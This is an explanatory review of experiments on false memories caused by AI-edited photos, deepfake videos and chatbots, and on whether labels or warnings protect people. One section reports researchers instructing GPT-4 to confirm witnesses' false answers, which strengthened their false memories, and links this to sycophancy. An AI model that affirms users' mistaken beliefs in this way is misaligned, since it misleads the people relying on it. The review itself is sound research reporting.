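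## What experiments with generative AI have found

Most of the first experiments on whether generative AI can cause false memories come from one group at the MIT Media Lab, which worked with Elizabeth Loftus of the mall study. People who saw AI-edited versions of pictures made more mistakes about the originals, and a chatbot that confirmed false details misled people more than a questionnaire did. But the group tested memory for pictures, a video and short articles, and never suggested to participants that an event had happened in their own lives. While the results are good evidence about memory for details people have just seen, they are much weaker evidence about whether an edited family photograph could produce a false memory like the balloon ride.

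### Editing 24 pictures

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 adults in the United States, aged 20 to 73. The researchers told participants that they would see some images, then "filtered" versions of them, and would give feedback on the filter. Participants had two minutes to swipe through 24 images, about five seconds each, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. The images included everyday scenes such as a wedding, news photographs of politicians and sport, and documentary images such as a portrait of an astronaut.

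Each of the four groups of participants then saw a different second set. One group of about 50 saw the originals again. Another saw the same 24 pictures after the researchers had edited 12 of them with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by making a woman smile, changing a runner's ethnicity, removing signs of melting ice or adding a military vehicle. A third group saw five-second videos that Luma's Dream Machine, an image-to-video model, had generated from the originals. The fourth saw videos generated from the edited pictures.

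The test came straight afterward. Participants saw each picture with the key detail masked and answered a question about the original, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table covers the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

| What people saw the second time | Wrong answers out of 12 | Correct answers out of 12 | Confidence in wrong answers |
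|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the edited pictures | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

The remaining answers, about two per person in every group, were "unsure". The groups did not differ reliably on the 12 pictures that nobody had edited, which suggests that they had similar memories to begin with.

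Pataranutaporn and colleagues count every wrong answer as a false memory and report the results mainly as ratios. Before rounding, the average number of wrong answers out of 12 was 2.265 for the original pictures, 3.765 for the edited pictures, and 4.640 for videos of the edited pictures. The edited pictures therefore led to 1.66 times as many wrong answers as the originals (published as 1.67), and the videos to 2.05 times as many. The edited pictures added 1.5 wrong answers (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.2), and the videos added 2.4 (roughly 1.6 to 3.2). The videos thus raised the share of wrong answers from 19% to 39%.

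It is less clear how much turning the edited pictures into videos added to their effect. People who saw the edits as videos gave about 0.9 more wrong answers than people who saw them as still pictures, but the researchers do not list this among their significant differences. They do report that the videos led to fewer correct answers (p = .008). People who saw videos made from the unedited photos also gave slightly more wrong answers than people who saw the photos themselves, though that difference could be due to chance. An image-to-video model generates what happens after the moment of the photo, so even a video made from a genuine photo contains something false.

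The published ratio of confidence in wrong answers between people who saw videos of the edits and people who saw the originals twice is 1.19, a gap of about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers calculated the averages. Ratings varied much more in the two groups that saw no edits (standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.2) than in the two that did (1.1 and 1.4). That would happen if the researchers counted people with no wrong answers as zeros, which would make those who did make mistakes in the no-edit groups look less confident than they were.

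### Which edits misled people

The researchers also compared edits to people, objects and surroundings.

| Share of wrong answers | Originals | Videos of originals | Edited pictures | Videos of edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 24% | 42% | 45% |
| Objects | 16% | 19% | 21% | 37% |
| Surroundings | 10% | 16% | 25% | 33% |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues state that wrong answers about surroundings rose 2.2 times in the group that saw videos of the edits, but their figures, 9.5% and 33.3%, give a ratio of 3.5. They also conclude that AI edits distort details about people less than other details. The ratios support this for surroundings, which participants got wrong least often to begin with, but not for objects. In absolute terms, the edited still pictures increased wrong answers most for details about people, by 23 percentage points, compared with 15 for surroundings and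 five for objects.

None of these comparisons is very reliable. Judging by the percentages, each category apparently contained only three pictures, so one unusually forgettable photograph could change the order. The researchers present this analysis as exploratory.

Wrong answers increased for everyday, news and documentary pictures. The statistical evidence was weakest for the everyday scenes, which are most like the photos in a family album, but it was still significant (p = .005). Younger people were slightly more susceptible, by about 0.3 wrong answers for every ten years of age. Familiarity with AI filters and distrust of official information made no reliable difference.

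### What the comparison leaves open

People in the control group saw the true pictures twice, while people in the editing groups saw each of the 12 true pictures once and then a false version. The difference in their wrong answers therefore combines the harm from seeing an edit with the benefit of seeing the original again. A group that saw the originals once and nothing afterward would have separated the two effects. The people who watched videos of the originals are a rough alternative comparison group, since they saw mostly accurate material in a new form. People who saw videos of the edits gave 1.6 times as many wrong answers as that group, and 2.05 times as many as the control group.

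Participants in every group, including the control group, also saw the label "AI-enhanced image" on the second set. The experiment shows that people can make these mistakes despite such a label, but not whether they would have made more without it. "Enhanced" is also a weak warning, since it could mean that a filter had sharpened the colours. To measure what a warning does, researchers have to vary it, as *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* did.

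The researchers also counted false memories generously. Some questions were about things they had added, and others were about things they had removed. Someone who saw soldiers in uniform, then saw an edited picture without the uniforms, and then denied having seen any uniforms gave a wrong answer, but didn't necessarily remember something that wasn't there. They may have forgotten the uniforms, or never noticed them in the five seconds they had.

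In that case, guessing from the second picture was reasonable, because the researchers had described it as a filtered version of the first. Other participants may have remembered both pictures but lost track of which came first, which would be a source monitoring error. The questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities, and a test a few minutes after the edits can't show which mistakes would last.

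### A misinformation study, and an earlier claim to video

The experiment is a misinformation study, not an implantation study, although the paper's subtitle says that AI-edited images and videos can "implant" false memories and its introduction compares the experiment with the balloon study. Nobody told the participants that they had been at the wedding or the protest. They could not check the edits against their own past, no relatives seemed to vouch for the edits, and they had little reason to care whether the bride had smiled.

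The 1978 road-sign experiment is a closer comparison. Mentioning the wrong sign instead of the right one reduced correct choices from 75% to 41%. In the 2025 AI experiment, 66% of answers were correct among people who saw the originals twice, compared with 44% among those who saw videos of the edits. The tests were too different for a strict comparison, partly because the students in 1978 could not answer "unsure". Still, these figures give no reason to think that generative AI distorts memory for details more than a misleading sentence did in 1978.

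Pataranutaporn and colleagues also write that they believe theirs is the first study of how manipulated videos affect false memories, but Nash, Wade and Lindsay had already studied this with doctored videos in 2009. Loftus, an author of the 2025 Pataranutaporn paper, also co-wrote a later history of the field, *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), which credits the 2009 studies with showing that doctored videos can distort both belief and memory. The claim to be first may hold for videos that an AI model generated from still pictures.

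### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

The same laboratory had already tested the effect of having an AI system ask the misleading questions. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short game, a quarter of them answered no questions. Another quarter answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online form, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

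The others answered the same questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. It followed a fixed script for half of them, while for the other half the language model GPT-4 also commented on their answers. All 200 people then played the game again and answered 25 questions about the robbery on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Any answer above 4 about one of the five false details counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 answered the questions again.

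| How people were questioned | False details accepted, same day | False details accepted, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. Participants who talked to the GPT-4 version accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details on the first day. That figure covers all five details, but Flam reported it in a newspaper column as about a third of participants recalling that the robbers came by car.

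Chan and colleagues emphasise that false memories induced by the GPT-4 chatbot were just as common a week later. However, the rate nearly doubled among people who had received no misleading questions, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 26 percentage points to 16. The first test may have caused this increase, because it asked everyone about the false details, including whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. A week later, some people may have remembered the tattoo but not that it came from a question.

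The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the form did (p = .59), so it seems to matter little whether a chatbot or a form asks the question. GPT-4's comments on people's answers made the difference. The researchers had instructed it to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer matched the evidence, and people who rejected it that theirs did not. When one participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not coincide with "the records we have". The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

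The experiment by Chan and colleagues shows that a language model can deliver misleading suggestions without a person writing each reply. It can't show that AI made the suggestions more powerful, because no participants faced a human interviewer or read the same comments on a form. A human interviewer who said the same things might have misled people just as much. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback from interviewers strengthened witnesses' false memories.

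The experiment is also a poor basis for estimating how often an ordinary chatbot would do this. Chan and colleagues connect their results to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users. A sycophantic chatbot would confirm a witness's mistakes, but it would probably also have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo.

The finding that the GPT-4 chatbot doubled people's confidence in their false memories also needs correcting. The researchers scored confidence from 0 to 3, and any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1. Yet the group that was asked no questions averaged 0.48, so the average must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The GPT-4 group's higher average, 1.02, is therefore partly a result of the chatbot misleading more people.

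### Misleading summaries and misleading conversations

An AI system can also mislead people about something they have read. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested this with 180 people in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025). Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Each person read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then did a short unrelated task. Next, 36 people went straight to the memory test. The others first read a summary written by GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, and for half of each group the model mixed false points in with the true ones.

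Participants then said whether each of 15 points, ten true and five false, had appeared in the article. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. They were also less confident about the true points than people who had received honest summaries or conversations.

The result for misleading summaries is less certain. According to the abstract, they increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the researchers had little better than an even chance of detecting a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. A blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the rate of false memories after a misleading conversation at 2.92 times the control rate, but it doesn't give the control rate, so readers can't tell how many extra mistakes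 people made.

The same post quotes an example from a discussion of shoplifting. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were really a way to pay for surveillance, then asked for the user's view on balancing security and privacy. To answer the test correctly, the user had to remember that the rumour came from the conversation and not from the article. That is a difficult source monitoring task when both are about the same subject and the user saw them only minutes earlier. A user could answer incorrectly without believing the rumour.

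In its overview of the three studies, the MIT Media Lab says that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. The studies can't show that this capacity is unprecedented, because none of them compared AI with a person who made the same edit, asked the same questions or held the same conversation. They support a claim about scale much better, because software did most of the editing and all of the talking, whereas the researchers in the 2002 balloon study had to do all the editing and interviewing themselves.

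### People's own faces, photographs and ideas

No other laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of any of the three studies, and newer experiments have mostly used public figures or events that participants only watched. Loftus and colleagues describe doctoral research by Noor (2025), who showed hundreds of people a deepfake of Kim Kardashian marketing edible underwear. Participants later claimed to remember her being involved in selling the product, which does not exist. Loftus and colleagues accept that deepfakes may not create more false memories than a convincing story or photograph, consistent with the earlier comparisons with text. *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion* used Adobe Firefly, an image generator, to make fake pictures for a memory test about a house fire. But it tested whether a virtual reality experience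 would weaken the memory, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

*I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) is a qualitative study of 12 people who used generative AI to edit their own photographs. It explores editing as a way of remembering and did not test whether the edits gave anyone a false memory.

People who edit their own pictures know at the time what they changed, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that they eventually forget, and that the edit could then mislead them as much as one made by a stranger. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a preregistered experiment, gives some indirect support. In it, 184 people came up with ideas for solving problems and wrote a sentence about each idea, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of material from tasks where they had used AI, and they tended to overestimate their accuracy.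 They had the most trouble when AI had supplied either the idea or the sentence, but not both.

An edited snapshot is a similar mixture, mostly genuine with some parts generated by AI. But forgetting who wrote a sentence is very different from remembering an event that never happened. A person who forgets that they added a cousin to a wedding photograph still has to infer from the picture that the cousin came, and may do so without any sense of remembering it.

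For a piece of journalism, Requarth (2026) interviewed people who had made videos of themselves with Sora, an OpenAI app that the company closed after about six months. Andrew Deutsch, who has worked in animation and augmented reality for 20 years, made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he felt a "twitch of confusion", as if he faintly remembered the climb. He was remembering the video, and he knew that he had never made the climb. At most, this was a source monitoring error that he quickly corrected.

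Another user, Elena Piech, was most unsettled by videos set in her own apartment. Sora had apparently reconstructed the room from the background of a short recording she made to set up the app, and she described the result as "65 percent there". At first she thought OpenAI must have had access to her camera roll. Piech misjudged where a video came from rather than remembering something that never happened, but her reaction shows how a roughly accurate setting can make a fake harder to dismiss. By contrast, Loftus told Requarth that people would easily reject a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison if they had never been there.

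Both people work with this technology and were paying close attention to their own reactions, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are. Requarth calls the use of self-made deepfakes "uncharted territory" for memory research. Loftus and colleagues note that memory distortions in the older doctored-video experiments were strongest when the footage combined a participant's own likeness with plausible actions. A generated video of an ordinary evening at home would have both features, so an experiment could start there and test people weeks later, after they have had time to forget how the video was made.

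## Whether knowing that an image was altered protects memory

Andrew Deutsch knew the Mount Rushmore climb had never happened because he made the video himself, but for a moment he still felt as if he remembered it. If knowing that an image is fake protects people well, labeling edited pictures would remove most of their danger. Psychologists have two explanations for why doctored images mislead people, and each leads to a different prediction about labels.

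If the trust explanation is right, images mislead people because they look like proof, so telling people that a picture is fake should remove most of its effect. If the familiarity explanation is right, images make an event easy to picture whether or not people trust them, so much of the effect should remain.

In experiments, telling people that a particular image is fake usually weakens its influence on their beliefs but seldom removes it. In one small experiment that measured belief and memory separately, the false belief disappeared after the disclosure but some of the false memory remained.

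### Doctored photographs of public events

The trust explanation draws on studies of news events. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, showed people original or doctored photographs of the 1989 protest in Tiananmen Square and a peaceful anti-war protest in Rome in 2003. The study had 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). People who saw the doctored Beijing photograph gave larger estimates of the crowd's size. Those who saw the doctored Rome photograph, which suggested violence, recalled more physical confrontation, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join a protest in future. Sacchi and colleagues proposed that the doctored pictures affected memory because they looked authentic, so people elaborated on what they might have seen instead of rejecting the pictures at once.

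*False memories of fabricated political events* (Frenda, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) reports a much larger study, run in 2010 with the online magazine Slate. Each of 5,269 readers saw three real political events and one of five invented ones, all with photographs and captions. Half said they remembered the invented event, and 27% said they remembered seeing it at the time.

These results fit the trust explanation but do not test it, because people did not know about the fakes when they first answered. Some of the pictures were also weak evidence for the events. The invented event with the second-highest rate, at 65%, was an angry exchange between Dick Cheney and John Edwards about Cheney's daughter, illustrated with a genuine photograph from their debate. Another picture showed George W. Bush in a truck with the baseball player Roger Clemens, but only the caption placed the visit during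 Hurricane Katrina. Liberals' odds of remembering that event were also about three times those of conservatives.

Afterward, Frenda and colleagues told readers that one of the four events was false and asked them to identify it. Of those who had not claimed to remember the invented event, 73% chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who had. In total, 1,256 people, or 24% of the sample, had "remembered" an invented event and could not identify it even after being told that one of the four was false.

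A similar warning reduced false memories only slightly in a study run the week before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. In *False Memories for Fake News During Ireland's Abortion Referendum*, Murphy, Loftus, Grady and colleagues (2019) showed 3,140 people four real news stories and two invented ones, each with an unaltered photograph. Nearly half (48%) reported remembering at least one invented story. The researchers then said that some participants had seen fake stories and asked them to select any they thought were fake. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fake News Can Lead to False Memories* reports that many people did not reconsider what they had said they remembered.

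Both warnings came after people had committed to an answer, and people still had to work out which item was false. They have much less to work out when the notice is on the picture itself.

### A photograph marked "Photoshopped"

*Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* (Nash, 2018) tested such a notice. In 2013, Nash showed 203 adults in Britain a photograph of the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. A third saw a genuine picture of a runner passing cheering crowds. The others saw a version in which a graphic artist had added riot police and anti-Olympic placards and made the runner look worried. For half of the people who saw the doctored version, it had a prominent box in the corner with the words "Note: This image has been Photoshopped".

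Participants saw the picture twice. Nash then removed it and asked them to answer questions from memory. The main question was how many of every 1,000 spectators had come to protest rather than to support the relay. Other questions covered arrests, injuries, violence, how smoothly the relay had gone, and whether participants would attend a similar event.

Some people may have missed the notice or thought it referred to the colours, although 27 of 32 volunteers in a separate check could repeat the gist of it. Nash therefore ran two more experiments in which visible flaws could show that the picture was fake. They used a photograph of Prince William and Kate Middleton on their wedding day in 2011, with added protesters and police. One version was as convincing as the artist could make it. In the other, objects had the wrong size or colour, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel. For the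 last experiment, the artist also left coloured edges around some of the additions in the flawed version.

| Experiment | Genuine photo | Convincing fake | Labelled or obvious fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay (203 people) | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding (174 people) | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, repeated (212 people) | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The table gives the median estimate of protesters per 1,000 spectators. In every experiment, both kinds of fake produced significantly higher estimates than the genuine photograph, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. In the last experiment, the medians for the genuine photograph and the obvious fake were the same, but high estimates were more common among people who saw the fake, so the average was 29 for the genuine photograph and 60 for the fake.

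The effects were narrow and, in practical terms, small. Across the three experiments, the groups differed on eight of the 28 questions, whereas Sacchi and colleagues had found differences in 16 of 27 tests. Even the convincing torch relay picture raised the typical estimate only from 0.5% of the crowd to 3.5%, so most people still thought that nearly everyone had come to cheer.

Nash combined the experiments to estimate the effects more precisely. Because a few people gave enormous numbers, he measured how often a person from one group gave a higher answer than a person from another, then converted the result into standard deviations.

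| Question | Convincing fake vs. genuine | Labelled or obvious fake vs. genuine | Difference between the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.90) | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) | −0.20 (−0.40 to 0.00) |
| Arrests | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.52) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.63) | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) |
| Violence | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.50) | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.38) | −0.14 (−0.34 to 0.06) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. An effect of 0.70 means that, in about 69% of random pairs, the person who saw the convincing fake would give a higher estimate than the person who saw the genuine photograph. An effect of 0.50 corresponds to about 64%, and no effect to 50%. None of the other seven questions that Nash asked more than once showed a reliable effect.

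Nash expected disclosure to reduce the effect without eliminating it, but concluded that disclosure did not reliably reduce it. This is a fair reading of the statistics, but the best estimate for the main question is that disclosure removed slightly less than a third of the effect. In the torch relay experiment, the only one with a written notice, the effect fell from 0.82 to 0.48. Disclosure therefore quite likely has a modest benefit, but the experiments were too small to establish it.

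The comparison also lacked a group that saw no photograph, so it can't show what people would have guessed without one. The genuine pictures showed cheering crowds and may have lowered people's estimates. If so, people who completely ignored the labelled fake would still have given higher estimates than people who saw the genuine picture, and the fake would only appear to have influenced them.

It is also uncertain how many people in the wedding experiments noticed that the photograph was fake. Nash did not tell the main participants whether it was authentic. The volunteers who rated the bad versions as unconvincing had just heard that every picture they would see was doctored. One participant in the first two experiments found it strange that people had come to protest violently, which suggests that at least this person had not seen through the picture or its label.

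Nash suggests that the results arose because the pictures made protest feel familiar or reminded people of scenes from other events. News reports before the relay and the wedding had speculated about protests, so many people may already have imagined some. Suspicion about the study's purpose probably doesn't explain the results. In the last experiment, Nash added questions about policing as a decoy, and only five of 217 people came close to guessing the real aim.

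### How much of the effect trust explains

Trust seems to matter more when the doctored image is about the viewer. Nash and colleagues showed participants clips of simple actions. Clips that included the participant raised ratings of belief and memory by over 1.2 standard deviations more than clips of the researcher alone or of a stranger, though even the stranger clips had some effect. In a later paper, Nash wrote that credibility accounted for most, but not all, of the videos' effect on belief.

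The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "most", because seeing oneself on screen may also increase familiarity. Participants who saw themselves in the clips were slightly surer about actions they really had performed. Their average belief in those actions was 7.93 out of 8, compared with 7.77 for people who saw only the researcher and 7.35 for those who saw the stranger. Nash and colleagues argue that familiarity is unlikely to explain the much larger effect of the participants' own footage, because showing the researcher instead of the stranger raised belief in real actions but not in false ones.

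The clips of strangers also differ from a labelled fake. They lacked evidential value, but the experimenter never said that anything in them was false. The clearest sign that familiarity can affect memory without trust therefore comes from pictures that people had no particular reason to distrust, such as the animal photographs in Cardwell and colleagues' experiments.

Still, the comparison with the wedding photographs suggests that a believable disclosure may protect people better against false claims about their own lives than against false claims about the news. Few people remember how many protesters attended a royal wedding, so whatever comes to mind can shift their estimate. But people deciding whether they saluted two days ago can consult their own memory, and may need something that looks like proof before they overrule it.

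### Memories that outlast belief

Clark and colleagues tested this directly with their 20 participants, who had each seen two faked actions in a doctored video. About four hours after the participants first rated their memories and beliefs, the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked them to rate both again on the same eight-point scales.

| Type of action | Belief after disclosure | Change | Memory after disclosure | Change |
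|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed | 6.48 | −0.68 | 6.48 | −0.83 |
| Not performed, but in a doctored clip | 2.63 | −3.30 | 3.73 | −2.05 |
| Neither performed nor in a clip | 2.83 | +0.63 | 2.55 | +0.23 |

After the disclosure, belief in the faked actions fell to the same level as belief in actions that nobody had suggested. Memory ratings also fell, but stayed more than a point higher than for the unsuggested actions (p = .01). As a result, people reported remembering 17 of the 40 faked actions (42.5%) more strongly than they believed in them, which is the pattern of a nonbelieved memory. Before the disclosure, this number was six (15%). The number of faked actions with a gap of three points or more rose from two (5%) to ten (25%).

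The remaining memories were mostly weak, with an average rating of 3.73, below the middle of the scale. Participants also rated features of each memory, such as its visual detail and the sense of reliving the action. These ratings did not differ reliably between the faked actions and those that had not been suggested. Most people were probably left with something closer to a vague feeling of having done the action than a scene they could replay.

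Across all the actions, real and false, there were ten stronger cases, in which people gave a memory rating of 7 or 8 but a belief rating of 6 or less. These felt much like ordinary memories, including in how well people could recall where the others were in the room. Ten cases are too few to conclude much from, and some may have been real actions.

The experiment also lacked a group that rated the actions again without a disclosure. Some people may have repeated a milder version of their earlier answer on the memory scale but felt obliged to change their answer about belief. Because the final ratings came right after the disclosure, they can't show how long the memories lasted.

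There is other evidence that such memories occur outside the laboratory. Clark and colleagues cite a survey of 1,593 students by Mazzoni and others, in which nearly a quarter reported remembering an event that they no longer believed had happened. They had most often stopped believing in it because someone told them it hadn't happened. The balloon participant who still felt "in my head" that the ride was real after learning that the photograph was fake is a similar case.

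A nonbelieved memory does little harm as long as the person remembers why they stopped believing it. The risk is a sleeper effect, in which the person forgets the correction but still remembers the image. Clark and colleagues did not retest their participants weeks later to see whether this happened.

### Deepfakes that viewers knew were fake

The European Union's AI Act requires people who deploy an AI system to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol tested how well such disclosures work in three preregistered experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). They measured participants' judgments about someone else's guilt, not participants' memories.

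In the first two experiments, people watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, of a fictional local official in a bar admitting that he had taken a bribe. The deepfake version put one actor's face on another actor's body. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Before watching, some viewers read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat.

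Viewers rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say", and explained their ratings. The table shows how many both judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake (second experiment) | 86% | 62% | 47% |
| Bribe, real (second experiment) | 90% | 82% | 66% |
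| Meat, deepfake (third experiment) | 88% | – | 56% |
| Meat, real (third experiment) | 83% | – | 79% |

In the second experiment, only 10% of the people who saw the control video judged the official guilty on that basis. The results were similar in the first experiment, which had 175 people. There, 53% of those who saw the deepfake with a specific warning did so, compared with 12% of those who saw the control video.

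The specific warning clearly helped. In the second experiment, the average guilt rating was −0.29 for the control video, 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 for the deepfake with one, so the warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect. But it also made people less willing to rely on a real confession. The general warning lowered guilt ratings without making people more likely to think the video was fake, which suggests it made them vaguely distrustful. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings for this reason.

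Across the three experiments, 129 people who were warned before watching the deepfake said afterward that they thought it was fake. About half of them (64) still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

This overstates how many people believed something they knew to be false. The researchers seem to have counted anyone who answered "maybe", "probably" or "definitely" as knowing the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession is only "maybe" fake can reasonably think the speaker is "maybe" guilty. The average guilt rating among these viewers was between 0.4 and 0.9 in each experiment, closer to "maybe" than to "probably".

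The attention check may have added to the effect. To stay in the first two experiments, people who saw the confession had to know where the official said the money was hidden, which he revealed in the last few seconds. Viewers who stopped listening because they knew the video was fake would have failed the check and been excluded from the results.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise another difficulty. Viewers had to judge a fictional official from a video that was fake even within the fiction. Some may have responded as they would to a film, where viewers don't assume a character is innocent because an actor played him. The researchers found no sign of this confusion in people's explanations, but acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

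A larger follow-up reached a similar result with a video that accused somebody else. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered their ratings of his guilt in both experiments, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who saw no video. The warning said the content was "likely to be false", so a little remaining suspicion was reasonable.

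In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the supposed witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt ratings more than the deepfake warning did. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the video's effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation filled a gap in the story, and that people found it hard to give up a culprit once they had one.

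That explanation would apply equally to a written accusation because it does not depend on familiarity or imagery. The deepfake experiments therefore show that a video often still influences people who have been told it is fake, but they do not show that video is especially hard to disregard.

### Labels, warnings and the original picture

Some laws require labels on altered images, but there is little evidence on whether labels protect memory. Nash's torch relay experiment compared the same doctored photograph with and without a notice, but it concerned a public event and tested people within minutes. The MIT group tested an "AI-enhanced image" label without an unlabelled comparison. A useful label would have to state what had changed. People who see only "Photoshopped" know to be careful but have to guess whether the police, the placards or only the colours are false.

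Warnings before viewing have somewhat better support. They reduced the influence of deepfakes on judgment in both the Bristol experiments and the larger follow-up. For memory, Nash cites older experiments in which people resisted misleading information better if they had been warned first, though the warnings usually did not eliminate its effect. An early warning lets people pay attention to where each detail comes from, which is much harder to reconstruct later. The warnings in the deepfake experiments were hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while the labels on real platforms are often small and easy to overlook.

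Telling people afterward that images were faked works well at reducing false belief if the correction is specific and comes from someone who knows what was faked. When Clark and colleagues told participants which clips were fake, belief in the faked actions fell to the same level as belief in actions that nobody had suggested. After the vaguer announcements in the Slate and referendum studies, many people still defended an invented event.

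None of these experiments showed people the original after the doctored version. If doctored images distort memory mainly because people trust them, seeing the original should add little to a believable label. But if they distort memory by giving people a false scene to picture, the original could help in a way that a label can't, by giving people the correct scene to remember instead.

Showing people the original photograph also corrects only some kinds of fake. It would show that the bride was not smiling or that no police stood by the road. For an event that never happened, such as the balloon ride, no original exists, only the unrelated snapshots from which someone cut the faces.

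## What the evidence predicts for edited personal photo archives

Unlike the faked balloon ride, an edited family photograph usually has an original, and the main photo apps normally keep it. But the owner may not look at the original again, or may forget it exists. The experiments suggest that edited archives will often mislead people about details of real events, such as who sat at the end of a table or whether the sun was out. Edited archives should seldom make people remember a whole event that never happened, because scrolling through an album involves little of the deliberate imagining that helped produce such memories in the laboratory. Nobody has yet tested either prediction with people's own photographs over months or years.

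### What photo apps change and what they keep

Google Photos lets users make large changes to what a picture shows. Google's help page *Edit your photos* explains how to circle a person or object and then erase, move or resize it, or replace it by typing a description of something else. Other tools extend a picture past its edges or turn a still into a moving "cinematic" photo. Users can also ask for an edit in words. When Google (2026) brought this feature to India, its examples were removing a friend's sunglasses, opening their eyes and making them smile. The app makes these edits using other pictures of the friend in the user's library.

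Some group photographs are composites. Silicon Republic's *Google Photos increases transparency with new AI label* quotes Google's explanation that the Pixel phone features Best Take and Add Me blend images taken close together in time. Every face may be genuine even though the people never looked that way at the same moment.

In September 2026, Apple released iOS 27 with the expanded photo-editing tools it had announced in June (Apple, 2026). Clean Up removes distractions, Extend fills in scenery beyond the frame, and Spatial Reframing shifts the camera's apparent position and generates whatever the new angle exposes. PetaPixel's *Apple’s Photos App is Getting Three New AI-Powered Editing Tools* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Clean Up removed several people from one picture. Apple's camera chief, Jon McCormack, says in *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*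 that the company is more measured than its competitors. Phones from Google and Samsung also let users move people around and add new objects.

Users request most of these edits. Google Photos suggests some, but the user still has to choose one and save it. Saved edits then sync by default. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, iCloud Photos saves an edit across all of a person's devices, and Google Photos syncs it to the user's account if backup is on. The owner of a picture in a shared Google album can also save an edit for everyone in the album to see.

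Google Photos and the iPhone's Photos app usually let people get the original back. In Google Photos, "Save" changes the picture but lets the user revert it, while "Save as copy" creates a second picture and leaves the first unchanged. The copy can't be reverted, so if the owner later deletes the original as a duplicate, only the altered version remains. The iPhone app keeps the original, and "Revert" undoes the AI edit, according to Beebom's *How to Use Clean Up Tool in iOS 27 Photos App*.

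The apps also record edits, but less reliably. According to Google, the "How this was made" panel in Google Photos can show a picture's edit history and whether AI was involved. To find it, users must open a menu, tap "About" and scroll down. Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* warns that not every image has this information and that the underlying metadata can be modified. In June, Apple promised to add a hidden watermark called SynthID to photos adjusted with its AI. By September, Apple (2026) was promising it in a later update and only for "most edited images".

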